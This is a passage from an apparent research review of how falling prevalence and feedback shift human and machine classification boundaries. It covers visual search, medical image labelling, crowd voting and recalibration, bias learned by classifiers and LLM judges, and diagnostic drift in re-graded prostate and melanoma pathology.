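The explanation for the shift without feedback is less certain. If people widen a category because they misread a fall in their yes answers, warning them that targets will become rarer should help, but it did not in the Harvard studies. Range-frequency theory and carry-over between judgments could explain why, since neither depends on what people believe about prevalence. But neither explains why feedback reverses the shift, so more than one process may be involved.

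### Visual search and identity checks

Most studies of the low-prevalence effect use visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compares the same search task with and without feedback. People looked for a T among Ls in blocks where 80% or 20% of the displays contained a T. The 106 people who got feedback missed more targets in the 20% blocks and gave up sooner when there was no T. The 98 people without feedback showed no reliable change in misses or search time, but made more false alarms when targets were rare.

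Cox interprets the extra false alarms as the effect found by Levari and colleagues. The results fit that effect, but a T is a much clearer category than "blue" or "unethical". People who suspect they are overlooking targets may guess yes more often without changing their idea of a T.

Across the wider search literature, feedback seems to change the size of the shift but not its direction. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people's criterion was 1.80 standard deviations more conservative at low prevalence than at medium prevalence (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), and d′ did not change reliably. Feedback after each trial increased the shift by about 0.97 (0.08 to 1.86). Because this is well below 1.80, the estimates imply that people without feedback also became more conservative on average, which conflicts with Cox's result. But the estimate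 for feedback is imprecise, and the true difference could be very small or large enough to account for the whole shift.

The direction of the effect is much better established than its size, and the average of 1.80 may be too high. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when researchers mainly publish striking results. Caruso and colleagues also found about 140 eligible comparisons but had usable data for fewer than half.

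Identity checks are closer to content review, because the screener compares two things and makes a judgment. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) reports three online experiments in which people compared 100 faces with photographs on identity documents. Mismatches, which stood for fake IDs, made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the pairs. The analysis of the largest experiment included 1,462 people, among them bar staff, police officers and security guards who checked IDs at work.

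People who rarely saw fake IDs accepted more of them, and people who rarely saw genuine IDs rejected more of them. Feedback made both effects larger. The professionals did no better than the public and were just as prone to these effects. Each person saw only one level of prevalence, though, so the experiments show that people settle on different standards at different levels, not that one person's standard moves over time.

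In the third experiment, professionals who used digital aids at work accepted fakes about 12 percentage points more often than those who did not. Weatherford and colleagues suggest that the tools may draw attention away from the face and to the document. The tools varied widely, and people who use them may do different jobs, so this is weak evidence that the tools caused the errors.

Studies of face matching without feedback have had mixed results. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* lists one that found people more willing to report a mismatch when mismatches were rare, another that found a small effect in the same direction, and a third that found no significant change. The paper suggests that widening may be strongest where there is no clear standard for what counts, as with colours and ethics. This could explain why the effect is weak for faces, which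 either match or don't. It fits less well with the extra false alarms in Cox's search for a T.

### Do experts shift too?

The blast-cell study, published in 2025, compared 25 novices with 21 professionals, most of them medical technologists. Blast cells are abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Participants saw images of single cells for two seconds each and said whether each was a blast. The task was run once with feedback and once without, and each time the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20% partway through. Nobody told participants how common blasts would be.

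With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report a blast after the fall, but the experts shifted less. Experts who reviewed more than 1,000 blood smears a year still shifted, as did those who reviewed fewer than 500. Without feedback, neither group changed reliably. Among people who started without feedback, the novices' c went from 0.04 to −0.09 and the experts' from 0.37 to 0.31. Both changes are toward a wider category, but they could easily be due to chance.

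The experts started at 0.37, so they leaned towards answering no before receiving any feedback. They may have brought this habit from work, where they expect blasts to be rare. Knowing the prevalence can apparently replace feedback. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of images, people who were told the prevalence at the start of each block became more conservative when it was low, even without feedback on their answers. This may also be why radiologists miss more cancers in the clinic, where they seldom learn at once whether they were right but know that most patients are healthy.

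Blood laboratories can resemble a flagging system. In many large hospitals an automated analyser screens the samples first, so technologists see a higher proportion of abnormal cells than occurs across all patients, and pathologists see a higher proportion still. If these experts rely on how common abnormal cells are among patients in general, they may be too reluctant to call a cell abnormal.

*Hip fracture or not?* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2023) found that experts and novices shifted in opposite directions. Medical practitioners judged sets of 50 hip X-rays in which either 80% or 20% showed a fracture. They had no time limit and no feedback during the task. The experts were radiologists, orthopaedists and emergency physicians, and the novices were medical students and doctors from other specialties.

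| Group | c with 80% fractures | c with 20% fractures |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| Novices | 0.00 | −0.11 |

The experts were more reluctant to report a fracture in the set where fractures were rare, while the novices were more willing. Zhang and colleagues think the experts drew on their experience of how common fractures are, while the novices expected about half the images to show one. This explanation fits the novices' behaviour but fits the experts' less well, because a fixed belief about how common fractures are should make them equally cautious with both sets.

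The evidence for opposite shifts is weak. The difference between the two groups' shifts was only just significant (p = 0.04), and neither group's shift was significant by itself. The two sets also had only 15 images in common, so part of the difference could come from the X-rays. The blast-cell study is better evidence because it compared the same people on images from the same pool. It found no reliable shift in experts who received no feedback.

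### How long the effect of feedback lasts

In the blast-cell study, novices who had finished the feedback condition at 20% prevalence went straight to a stream with 50% blasts and no feedback. Their c was 0.83 over the first 60 images of that stream and 0.91 over the last 60. They showed no sign of noticing that blasts had become more common. A reviewer whose decisions were closely corrected in a low-prevalence queue might likewise remain too reluctant to flag violations after moving to a queue with many more of them.

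A larger study suggests that such habits can last for a day or more. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, used DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete to label medical images. Over six days, 803 people judged whether pictures of skin lesions showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 images, of which 20% or 50% were melanomas, and was done with or without feedback. People could do several blocks, which gave Wolfe 2,080 pairs of consecutive blocks to compare.

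After a 20% block with feedback, people were more reluctant to report melanoma in the next block, whatever its type. After a 50% block with feedback, they were more willing to report it. These carry-over effects were small to moderate, but they were as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first. They also did not fade measurably as the gap between blocks grew, although only about a sixth of the pairs of blocks were a day or more apart. Wolfe compares the effect to education because people seem to learn a standard from the feedback and keep it.

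Blocks without feedback had little or no effect on the next block, but there was hardly any widening to carry over. Without feedback, the average c was 0.34 at 50% prevalence and 0.31 at 20%, a difference that was not significant. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether a reviewer whose category has widened would return to her old boundary after a break.

It does suggest that the mix of items used in training matters. New reviewers often practise on examples with known answers, and trainers may include many violations so that people learn to recognise them. If the results apply to such work, these reviewers would at first be more willing to call an item a violation than colleagues who trained on a realistic mix. But Wolfe's participants did the same task in both blocks, and he notes that the effect might not carry over from training to real work.

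### Which feedback reviewers get

Reviewers rarely learn at once whether a verdict was right, because if someone could supply the correct answer for every item, there would be no need for a reviewer. The feedback they do get is late and partial, and it usually reveals one kind of mistake more than others. The predictions in this table are inferences from the experiments above, not findings about reviewers at work.

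| Source of feedback | Mistakes it reveals | Predicted change when targets become rare |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Wider category, or no change |
| Audit of a random sample of verdicts | Mostly false alarms | Narrower category |
| Audit of yes verdicts only | False alarms only | Narrower category |
| Appeals against removals | False alarms only | Narrower category |
| Complaints about items left up | Misses only | Wider category |
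| Test items that are known targets | Misses only | Fewer misses, mainly of similar targets |

Random audits reveal mostly false alarms only if targets are rare in the queue, as in the example with 10% targets. Many audits are also not random. In OpenAI's label audits, for instance, annotators had already marked half of the items as undesired, so any mistakes among those would be false alarms.

Appeals are more one-sided still. People whose posts a platform removes have a reason to object, while the reviewer may never again see a harmful post that stays up. Wolfe points out that airport screeners are in a similar position. They may learn that a suspicious bag was harmless when someone opens it, but they probably don't hear about a weapon that got through. Complaints about harmful items that reviewers left up would push reviewers the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe a simulated mammography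 task in which people became too ready to report cancer when summaries after each block exaggerated their misses.

Researchers have studied test items more directly than any other form of feedback. Many countries require airports to use software that inserts pictures of weapons into some X-rays of real bags and tells screeners at once when they have spotted one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on students searching for letters. The students saw 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which had a target, mixed with 50 test displays that all had one. This raised the overall share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, and the students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays without making more false alarms.

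The benefit depended on the kind of target. In a later experiment with two targets, the hit rate for the one that appeared in most of the test displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The hit rate for the other rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Test items helped even without feedback, and eye tracking indicated that they led people to look first at objects resembling the common test target. A set of test items made up of racial slurs might therefore help moderators notice slurs but give them little help with veiled threats.

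Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in 2007 Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find more rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

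Late feedback may have less effect than these predictions imply. In nearly all the experiments, people learned the answer immediately. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of feedback given only after a block of trials, but their estimate rests on six comparisons from a single publication. Lyu and colleagues called for experiments with delayed or partial feedback, which most reviewers are likely to get.

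The experiments also had a fixed answer key. If auditors' own boundaries have widened, they will mark some of a reviewer's correct "no" verdicts as misses, and she will learn the wider boundary from the audit meant to keep her consistent.

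## A medical labelling platform: from reviewers' bias to the trained classifier

A shift in reviewers' standards lasts longer if the classifier learns it. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), Epping, Caplin and colleagues traced such a shift from individual labels to the combined labels of a crowd, and then to neural networks trained on the crowd's labels. Participants judged whether a picture of a white blood cell showed a blast, the kind of abnormal cell used in the blast-cell study. The main experiment ran on DiagnosUs, the labelling app Wolfe had used for his melanoma experiment. Two of the six authors list an affiliation with Centaur Labs, the company behind the app.

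Blasts have a more objective definition than hate speech, but experts still disagree about some cells. Three specialists in blood pathology provided the reference labels, and *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that all three agreed on 547 images in a pool of 748.

### How a majority vote can make a shared error worse

Operators often have several people label the same item and take the majority answer. This removes many errors if people make different mistakes. But low prevalence can make all the labellers stricter at once, so they make the same mistakes, which a majority vote doesn't remove.

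Epping and colleagues first examined this with existing data from *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making* (Trueblood, Eichbaum and colleagues, 2021). The data came from 96 students, who knew before each block what share of the images were blasts but got no feedback on their answers after the practice blocks. In one experiment, 39 students saw blocks with 25%, 50% or 75% blasts. In the other, 57 students did two balanced blocks, then twelve with either 10% or 90% blasts.

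Students missed a larger share of blasts when blasts were rarer. At 10% prevalence, individuals missed 51.1% of them. Epping and colleagues simulated a crowd by drawing seven students' answers to each image at random and taking the majority, and they repeated this 100 times. The crowd made fewer errors than individuals in most conditions, but misses at 10% prevalence and false alarms at 90% became more common as the crowd grew from one person to seven.

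A little algebra explains the exceptions. Suppose three people label an image independently and each is right with probability p. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), since any one of the three could be the person who is wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Subtracting p from this gives p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is between 0 and 0.5. If each person is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of seven 29%. At the students' average of 48.9%, the loss from voting would be tiny if all blasts were equally hard to recognise. But some are harder than others, and voting lowers accuracy most on those that nearly everyone misjudges.

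The same arithmetic applies when a category widens. If 40% of reviewers would call a comment abusive in January and 60% would in June, the chance that a single reviewer calls it abusive rises by 20 percentage points, but the chance that a majority of seven does rises from 29% to 71%, or 42 points. For items near the boundary, majority voting therefore hides disagreement between reviewers and enlarges a shift they share. Storing the share of yes votes instead of the majority answer would avoid this enlargement.

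The students' strictness was less clearly a mistake, because a stricter standard reduces total errors when targets are rare. Trueblood and colleagues also separated two ways prevalence can affect an answer. People may lean towards one answer before they look (response expectancy), or they may weigh what they see differently (stimulus evaluation). The students showed more of the first, and 19 medical laboratory professionals showed more of the second. A change in how people weigh the evidence is closer to a change in the concept itself, but we cannot tell it from a habit of answering no using the criterion, c.

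### The experiment on DiagnosUs

The field experiment tested whether an operator could change people's labels by changing only the feedback. DiagnosUs mixes images with known answers into each contest. People learn whether they labelled these feedback images correctly, and their results on them decide who wins the prizes, which ranged from $1 to $30 in this experiment. They get no feedback on the other images, which are the ones the customer wants labelled.

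Epping and colleagues kept the share of blasts at 20% among the images without feedback. Among the images with feedback, a third of the total, the share was either 20% or 50%. Some people answered yes or no, while others used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast. This made four conditions, with 290 people divided among them. The analysis included only people who judged at least 200 images. There was no time limit.

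When 20% of the images with feedback showed blasts, individuals missed 35–40% of the blasts in the images without feedback and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the harmless cells. When the share was 50%, they missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. This agrees with Wolfe's finding that people carry a standard learned from feedback into later work. However, the change also raised the share of blasts across all images from 20% to about 30%, so the experiment does not completely separate the effect of feedback from that of prevalence.

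For each image, the researchers then combined nine randomly chosen answers, using the share of yes answers in the yes-or-no conditions and the average probability in the others. In the yes-or-no condition with 20% blasts in the feedback, the crowd missed 28% of the blasts, while individuals missed 35–40%. If all blasts had been equally hard and people's errors independent, nine votes should have reduced the miss rate to 17–27%. The crowd did slightly worse than that, as one would expect if people tended to miss the same cells.

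Individuals missed blasts at similar rates whether they gave probabilities on a slider or answered yes or no, but the average of nine probabilities missed far fewer than the majority of nine yes-or-no answers. A majority vote treats a "no" from someone who puts the probability at 45% the same as a "no" from someone who puts it at 2%, while averaging the probabilities keeps that difference.

### Recalibrating the labels

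People's probabilities can be too low or too high in a consistent way, and a set of images with known answers makes it possible to correct them. Epping and colleagues used a formula that works on log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds is 0 when p is 0.5, about 1.39 when p is 0.8 and about −1.39 when p is 0.2. The corrected probability f comes from

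ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The number β moves every answer up or down, while α spreads answers away from 0.5 if it is greater than 1 and draws them towards 0.5 if it is between 0 and 1. With α = 1 and β = 1, an answer of 0.30 becomes 0.54, which changes a no into a yes, while an answer of 0.10 becomes 0.23 and remains a no. This has the same effect as lowering the cutoff for yes from 0.50 to 0.27.

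The researchers fitted α and β separately for each person, using that person's answers to the feedback images. They then averaged the corrected answers of nine people and, in one version, applied the formula again to the averages. The table shows the results when 20% of the feedback images showed blasts. The last column follows from the two error rates, given that 20 of every 100 images show blasts.

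| Labels | Blasts missed | False alarms | Errors per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% | 15–20 |
| Individuals, corrected | 58% | about 3% | about 14 |
| Crowd, yes-or-no answers | 28% | under 3% | 6–8 |
| Crowd, average of corrected answers | about 55% | under 3% | 11–13 |
| Crowd, average corrected again | about 9% | about 3% | about 4 |

Correcting individuals made them miss many more blasts. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person had judged too few feedback images for a stable estimate, so the formula overcorrected. Signal detection theory points to a further reason. If π is the prevalence of targets, a person makes the fewest errors in total when

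c = ln((1 − π) / π) / d′

Someone who misses 37.5% of blasts and raises false alarms on 12.5% of harmless cells has a d′ of about 1.47. At 20% prevalence, that person would make the fewest total errors with a c of about 0.94, which would produce 58% misses and 5% false alarms. The correction produced rates very close to these. It somewhat reduced individuals' total errors by making them stricter. When targets are rare, a calibrated probability for a doubtful image is usually below one half, so an operator who wants fewer misses has to choose a lower cutoff as well as calibrate the probabilities.

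Correcting the crowd's averages worked much better. The uncorrected averages were far too low. Roughly 75% of the images with an average between about 0.29 and 0.43 were blasts. One likely cause is that each person sensibly stayed close to the low base rate. Nine cautious answers of 0.35 are together much stronger evidence than one, but averaging them still gives 0.35. This correction moved many of these images above 0.5, and misses fell from about 55% to 9% with only a small rise in false alarms.

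The same method could in principle reverse a widening of the category. If reviewers began to give ordinary rude comments high probabilities of being abusive, fitting to anchor items with fixed labels would lower β and bring the probabilities down. Like an audit, this would work only if the people who set the reference labels had not drifted themselves.

### How much of the bias the networks learned

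Epping and colleagues next trained image classifiers on the crowds' labels. They further trained GoogLeNet, a network already trained to recognise everyday objects, on about 80% of the cell images and compared its classifications of the remaining images with the specialists' labels. They did this 100 times for each kind of label, dividing the images differently each time.

Networks trained on the yes-or-no labels that had missed 28% of blasts missed 24% themselves, so most of the crowd's bias had passed into the classifier. The networks missed fewer blasts when the people who labelled their training images had received balanced feedback. Among the networks trained on labels from the 20% conditions, those trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest. *Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems*, a companion paper by the same team, likewise found that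 training on recalibrated probabilities made models more accurate.

The small improvement from 28% to 24% may have come from the network correcting random errors. If a crowd mislabels one blast but correctly labels several that look like it, a network can learn the right answer from the others, but not if the crowd mislabels the whole group. Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, added artificial errors to outlines of brain tumours in scans and similarly found that networks were fairly robust to errors with no consistent direction but sensitive to biased ones.

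The experiment on DiagnosUs is direct evidence that a bias shared by human labellers can pass into a trained model. That bias made the category narrower, because people called too few cells blasts. The training method treats the two labels alike, so a bias towards calling cells blasts should pass into the model in much the same way, but the experiment did not test this. Epping and colleagues compared groups of people who had received different feedback and did not follow anyone over months. They also did not send the networks' flags back to those people for another round of labelling, so the experiment did not test whether the model's bias passes back to people.

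### Whether the classifier adds a bias of its own

A classifier can favour one label even if every training label is correct. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that when two classes are hard to tell apart, a classifier that makes the fewest possible errors may predict the more common one almost every time. The formula for the best c shows that this tendency grows as d′ falls. If 40% of items are targets, the best classifier flags about 38% of items when d′ is 2, about 20% when it is 0.5, and about 5% when it is 0.25.

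This tendency narrows the category when targets are rare. It did not appear in the miss rates of the yes-or-no networks on DiagnosUs, which missed slightly fewer blasts than the labels they learned from. Its strength depends on how well the classifier separates the classes and where the operator sets the cutoff.

Albrecht and Spektor's simulation is the closest attempt to put a machine learner through the Harvard dot task. Their small network found only 61% of the items in a category that had become rare. It was a recurrent network, which processes items in order and keeps some memory of earlier ones. Its recurrent layer had a single unit, and it read sequences of five numbers between 0 and 1. In the first 500 training examples, all numbers were equally likely. In the next 500 and in the test stream, 90% came from the lower half of the range, which made the upper category rare.

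The 61% is weaker evidence of a shift towards the common category than it seems, because the training labels were partly random near the midpoint. A number x received the upper label with probability 1/(1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5))). Under that rule, about 9% of all items in the test stream would come from the upper half and carry the upper label, and about 6% would come from the lower half and carry it by chance. The total, nearly 16%, matches the 161 items out of 999 that Albrecht and Spektor counted as members of the rare category. A network whose boundary had stayed at the midpoint would find only the items from the upper half, or about 60% of the total. The only sign of narrowing is that about 1% of the network's positive answers were false alarms, instead of the 7% that an unmoved boundary would produce.

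Albrecht and Spektor got similar results with larger layers and other settings, but they acknowledge that more complex systems might behave differently. Their network learned a rule about a single number. Modern classifiers are first trained on enormous amounts of other data, and many are language models whose prompt includes a written policy and some labelled examples for each decision. Those examples and their labels can change the model's answers without retraining.

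Models tend to give a label more often when it is common among the examples in their prompt. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet example images of skin lesions with their diagnoses. As the share of cancers among the examples rose, the models diagnosed cancer more often in new images. These models are now old, but the result agrees with the narrowing that Albrecht and Spektor reported, because a prompt with few positive examples would make positive answers rarer.

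More recent models also show an effect in the other direction. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models decide refund and insurance requests under written policies, with three similar past cases in the prompt. On 65 close calls, changing the past decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points. With those decisions removed, its approval rate was 26.2 points lower when the past cases had stronger facts than when they had weaker ones, possibly because a doubtful request looks worse beside strong ones.

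These two effects resemble the contrast and repetition in Wilson's model of the dot experiments. If violations became rare in a moderation prompt, the mild items around a borderline comment might make it look worse, while their "no violation" labels would make the model less likely to flag it. Which effect would be stronger probably depends on the model and the prompt, and Yao and colleagues did not test a gradual fall in prevalence.

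Other items in the same prompt can influence a verdict even if they have no labels. Operators sometimes save money by asking a language model to judge many items in one prompt. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, gave five small open-weight models the same 2,000 items in different random batches of 25. When the models graded short answers or judged whether comments were harmful, regrouping the items changed 11–22% of their decisions. For four larger models, it changed 6–15%. Taking a majority vote over nine orders of the same batch removed less than half of the changes in the small models' decisions, because every vote came from a prompt with the same neighbouring items.

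A widened boundary could therefore affect a language model as soon as reviewers' new verdicts entered its store of past cases. The effect would probably be strongest for items that closely resemble a stored case. In a separate test by Yao and colleagues, changing the recorded decisions moved approvals by 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request, but by 9 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy.

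## Medical diagnosis: old slides read again and successive manuals compared

Pathologists keep the tissue they have judged, so researchers can show them the same specimens ten or twenty years later. These re-readings are evidence by analogy, because no classifier chose the specimens and no software was trained on the verdicts. But the readers were professionals judging real cases, and the re-readings span years, whereas the experiments on dots and blood cells lasted at most days.

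### Prostate biopsies graded twice

To grade a prostate cancer, a pathologist compares it with five patterns, numbered from 1 (least aggressive) to 5 (most aggressive). According to UConn Health, the University of Connecticut's medical centre, the pathologist scores the pattern that fills most of the tissue, scores the rest separately and adds the two numbers. The sum is the Gleason score, which runs from 2 to 10. The boundary between 6 and 7 matters to patients because men with a score of 6 or less can often choose active surveillance, which means regular checks instead of immediate surgery or radiotherapy.

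Peter Albertsen of the University of Connecticut and his colleagues (2005) used biopsies from 1,858 men diagnosed with cancer between 1990 and 1992. In 2002–2004 a pathologist graded the biopsies again without knowing the original scores. The average score rose from 5.95 to 6.8, and 55% of the biopsies received a higher score.

In *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, Semsarian, Ma and colleagues (2023) reviewed this study and three similar ones, led by Chism, Smith and Swanson. In all four, the second readers did not know the original grades.

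| Study | First grading | Second grading | Second reader | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chism | 1987–1993 | 1998 | One pathologist | 17 of 23 biopsies first scored 6 | 2 of 23 |
| Smith | 1989–1991 | 2000 | The two original pathologists | 10 of 38 specimens | 2 of 38 |
| Albertsen | 1990–1992 | 2002–2004 | One prostate specialist | 171 of 454 biopsies first scored 6 | 22 of 454 |
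| Swanson | 1985–1995 | Published 2020 | One specialist | 329 of 499 surgical specimens | 15 of 499 |

In every study, far more scores rose than fell. A score of 6 can change in either direction, so random inconsistency can't easily explain why 171 biopsies in Albertsen's study went up and only 22 went down.

A larger worry is that three of the studies relied on a single second reader, who may have been a severe grader. Pathologists working at the same time can grade very differently. In one experiment that Semsarian and colleagues describe, ten specialists graded the same 104 cases, and the share they scored 6 or lower ranged from 18.5% to 68.4%. With only one reader per period, a difference between two readers can be mistaken for a change in grading over the decades.

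Expertise might also matter, since the original readers were not all specialists. When 85 Swedish pathologists and trainees graded a set of images, they gave a lower grade than an expert panel 22.5% of the time and a higher one 7% of the time. A Welsh study found the reverse for cases that experts had scored 5 or 6, so specialists are not always the stricter group.

Smith's study avoids both problems because the same two people graded the same specimens each time, about a decade apart. Their standard appears to have moved. If each change had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur about 4% of the time. The evidence is modest, with only 38 specimens, but the design is close to the missing test of a flagging system's reviewers.

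### The Will Rogers effect

When the boundary of a diagnosis moves, outcomes can seem to improve even though no patient does better. Doctors call this the Will Rogers effect, after the comedian's joke that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

Suppose 10 of 100 patients with low-grade cancer die, and 20 of 50 patients with high-grade cancer die. Pathologists then start grading more severely and move 20 borderline patients, 5 of whom die, from the low-grade group to the high-grade group.

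| | Deaths in low-grade group | Deaths in high-grade group | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 of 100 (10%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| After | 5 of 80 (6%) | 25 of 70 (36%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |

Both death rates fall because the patients who moved had a death rate of 25%, higher than the low-grade group's and lower than the high-grade group's. Albertsen and colleagues found the same effect. Adjusted for Gleason score, the men's death rate from prostate cancer was 2.08 per 100 person-years with the old scores and 1.50 with the new ones. Both rates cover the same men and the same deaths, so the apparent 28% improvement came from the rescoring.

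A moderation team could make the same mistake. If its reviewers start removing mildly abusive comments, the comments left up will be less harmful on average, and so will the comments taken down. A manager might credit the moderators for the first change and better-behaved users for the second, even though only the boundary between the groups has moved.

### How much of the rise was a rule change

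Some of the increase in Gleason scores was deliberate. The International Society of Urological Pathology widened the definition of pattern 4 in 2005 and again in 2014. The profession also abolished patterns 1 and 2.

Chism, Smith and Albertsen had finished their re-readings before the 2005 revision took effect, so it cannot explain their results. Swanson's results probably reflect both drift and the new rules. Semsarian and colleagues suggest that Swanson's figure of 66% may mean the risk of upgrading is growing with time. But that figure covers specimens of every original score, while Albertsen's 38% covers only biopsies first scored as 6. Albertsen's figure across all scores was 55%, which is closer to Swanson's. The two studies also used different kinds of tissue and different score categories.

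National records give a rough idea of when scores rose. *Gleason inflation 1998-2011* (2015) analysed the scores of 97,168 Swedish men at diagnosis. Among those with early-stage tumours and moderate levels of PSA, a blood protein used to screen for prostate cancer, the share with a score of 7 or more rose from 16% in 1998 to 40% in 2011. It averaged 19% before the 2005 revision and 33% after. The rise began before the new rules but was much greater afterwards, which suggests that in Sweden the agreed revision mattered more than unannounced drift.

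In Britain, *Gleason drift in the NIHR ProtecT Study* found that the odds of a higher score category increased by 4.9% for each year of a trial that recruited men between 1999 and 2010. That compounds to about 61% over ten years. Neither study had the same tissue graded twice, so changes in the tumours or in how doctors sampled them may have contributed. For example, taking more tissue from each man makes the sample more likely to contain pattern 4.

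Drift is also hard to separate from revision. A committee that revises a definition may partly be writing down a drift that has already occurred in its members' practice. If so, a researcher who attributes every later change to the new rule will underestimate the drift.

Pathologists had reasons to raise their scores before the grading rules changed. When surgeons removed a prostate, the whole organ often showed a higher grade than the biopsy had, and pathologists became reluctant to give biopsies low scores. This feedback was one-sided, like complaints about posts that moderators left up. It came mostly from tumours that turned out to be worse than expected, and pathologists learned little from men whose low-grade tumours stayed in place and did no harm. Some of the apparent mistakes also came from sampling rather than judgment, because a needle can miss the most aggressive part of a tumour.

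The mix of cases was also changing. PSA testing spread in the late 1980s and 1990s and found many low-risk cancers, so aggressive patterns probably became a smaller share of what pathologists saw. The Harvard students widened their categories under similar conditions. None of the re-reading studies tested whether pathologists did the same, and pathologists also had feedback from surgery.

### Atypical moles and melanoma

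The evidence on skin cancer supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Frangos and colleagues (2012), in *Increased diagnosis of thin superficial spreading melanomas*, retrieved slides of 40 skin lesions from Massachusetts General Hospital. In 1988–1990 the hospital's pathologists had diagnosed 11 of them as thin melanomas and 29 as severely atypical moles, which look abnormal but are not cancer. In 2008–2009 nine specialists, some of whom had made the original diagnoses, reviewed all 40 lesions. On average, they called 18 of them melanoma.

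A majority of the readers agreed with all 11 of the original melanoma diagnoses and also called four of the 29 moles melanoma. The average reader's melanoma count rose by seven, but the majority count rose by only four because the readers did not all pick the same moles.

The choice of slides made an increase in melanoma diagnoses likely. Readers had to answer "melanoma" or "not melanoma", and far more of the slides had originally been labelled moles, so there were more labels that could change to melanoma than away from it. If readers had changed a fifth of the original labels at random, about six moles would have become melanomas and two melanomas moles, a net increase of about four melanomas. The moles were also borderline cases by definition, which makes their labels less stable than those of clear melanomas.

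Pathologists often diagnose such lesions inconsistently. *Do we need to rethink the diagnoses melanoma in situ* (Semsarian, Ma and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of 187 pathologists who sorted lesions into five classes. For the class that includes severely atypical moles and melanoma in situ (an early form confined to the top layer of skin), pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 60% of the time. *Not Your Mother's Melanoma* notes that some readers in the hospital study changed their diagnoses from benign to melanoma after twenty years, but also that a doctor may change a diagnosis after as little as eight months. Changes from benign to melanoma therefore can't show drift without a count of the same reader's changes in the other direction.

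The second re-reading in Semsarian and colleagues' melanoma review has the same problem even more clearly, because every lesion started in the most harmless group and none could move down. Two specialists re-read 1,179 lesions that pathologists had called ordinary moles in the 1980s and reclassified 117 (10%) as atypical. Semsarian and colleagues interpret both studies as signs that pathologists have implicitly lowered their thresholds, though they rate both at high risk of bias. This interpretation is plausible, but the prostate studies support it better, because their scores could have fallen and seldom did.

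A second look can also make a diagnosis less severe. *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ* (Greco, Di Guardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 1,491 lesions in which diagnoses disagreed in a third of cases, and reviewers changed 72% of the disputed ones to something benign. Expertise again complicates comparisons between periods. Greco and colleagues report that skin specialists tend to give more severe diagnoses than general pathologists do for the same lesions, and that specialists with larger caseloads are more severe still. They suggest that experience may make people more sensitive to suspicious patterns and that fear of lawsuits may play a part. If so, pathologists get lopsided feedback, because a patient may sue over a missed melanoma but few patients ever learn that a removed mole was harmless.

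Counting diagnoses is no substitute for reading old slides again. In Denmark, diagnoses of melanoma in situ increased by 476% in men and 357% in women between 1999 and 2019, while deaths from melanoma stayed about the same. Doctors also took many more biopsies in those years. Lower thresholds for diagnosis may have contributed to the increase, but it is impossible to tell how much from the number of diagnoses alone.

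No comparable test seems to exist for early breast lesions. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) consists of abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. In *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, Ma, Semsarian and colleagues (2023) searched for studies in which pathologists had read the same DCIS slides at different times to look for drift, but found none.

### Lung cancers that kept their labels

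Some diagnoses barely changed over forty years. *Historical Changes in Histological Diagnosis of Lung Cancer* (Utada, Yonehara and Ozasa, 2019) covers 1,025 Japanese lung cancers diagnosed between 1958 and 1999. A panel of pathologists reviewed the tissue using the World Health Organization's 2004 classification, and the researchers treated the panel's diagnoses as correct.

The original doctors had recognised 91% of the cases that the panel called adenocarcinoma and 92% of those it called squamous cell carcinoma. These proportions were similar throughout the period, but small cell carcinoma was different.

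| Period of diagnosis | Small cell cancers originally recognised |
|---|---|
| 1958–1969 | 47% |
| 1970–1979 | 61% |
| 1980–1989 | 98% |
| 1990–1999 | 95% |

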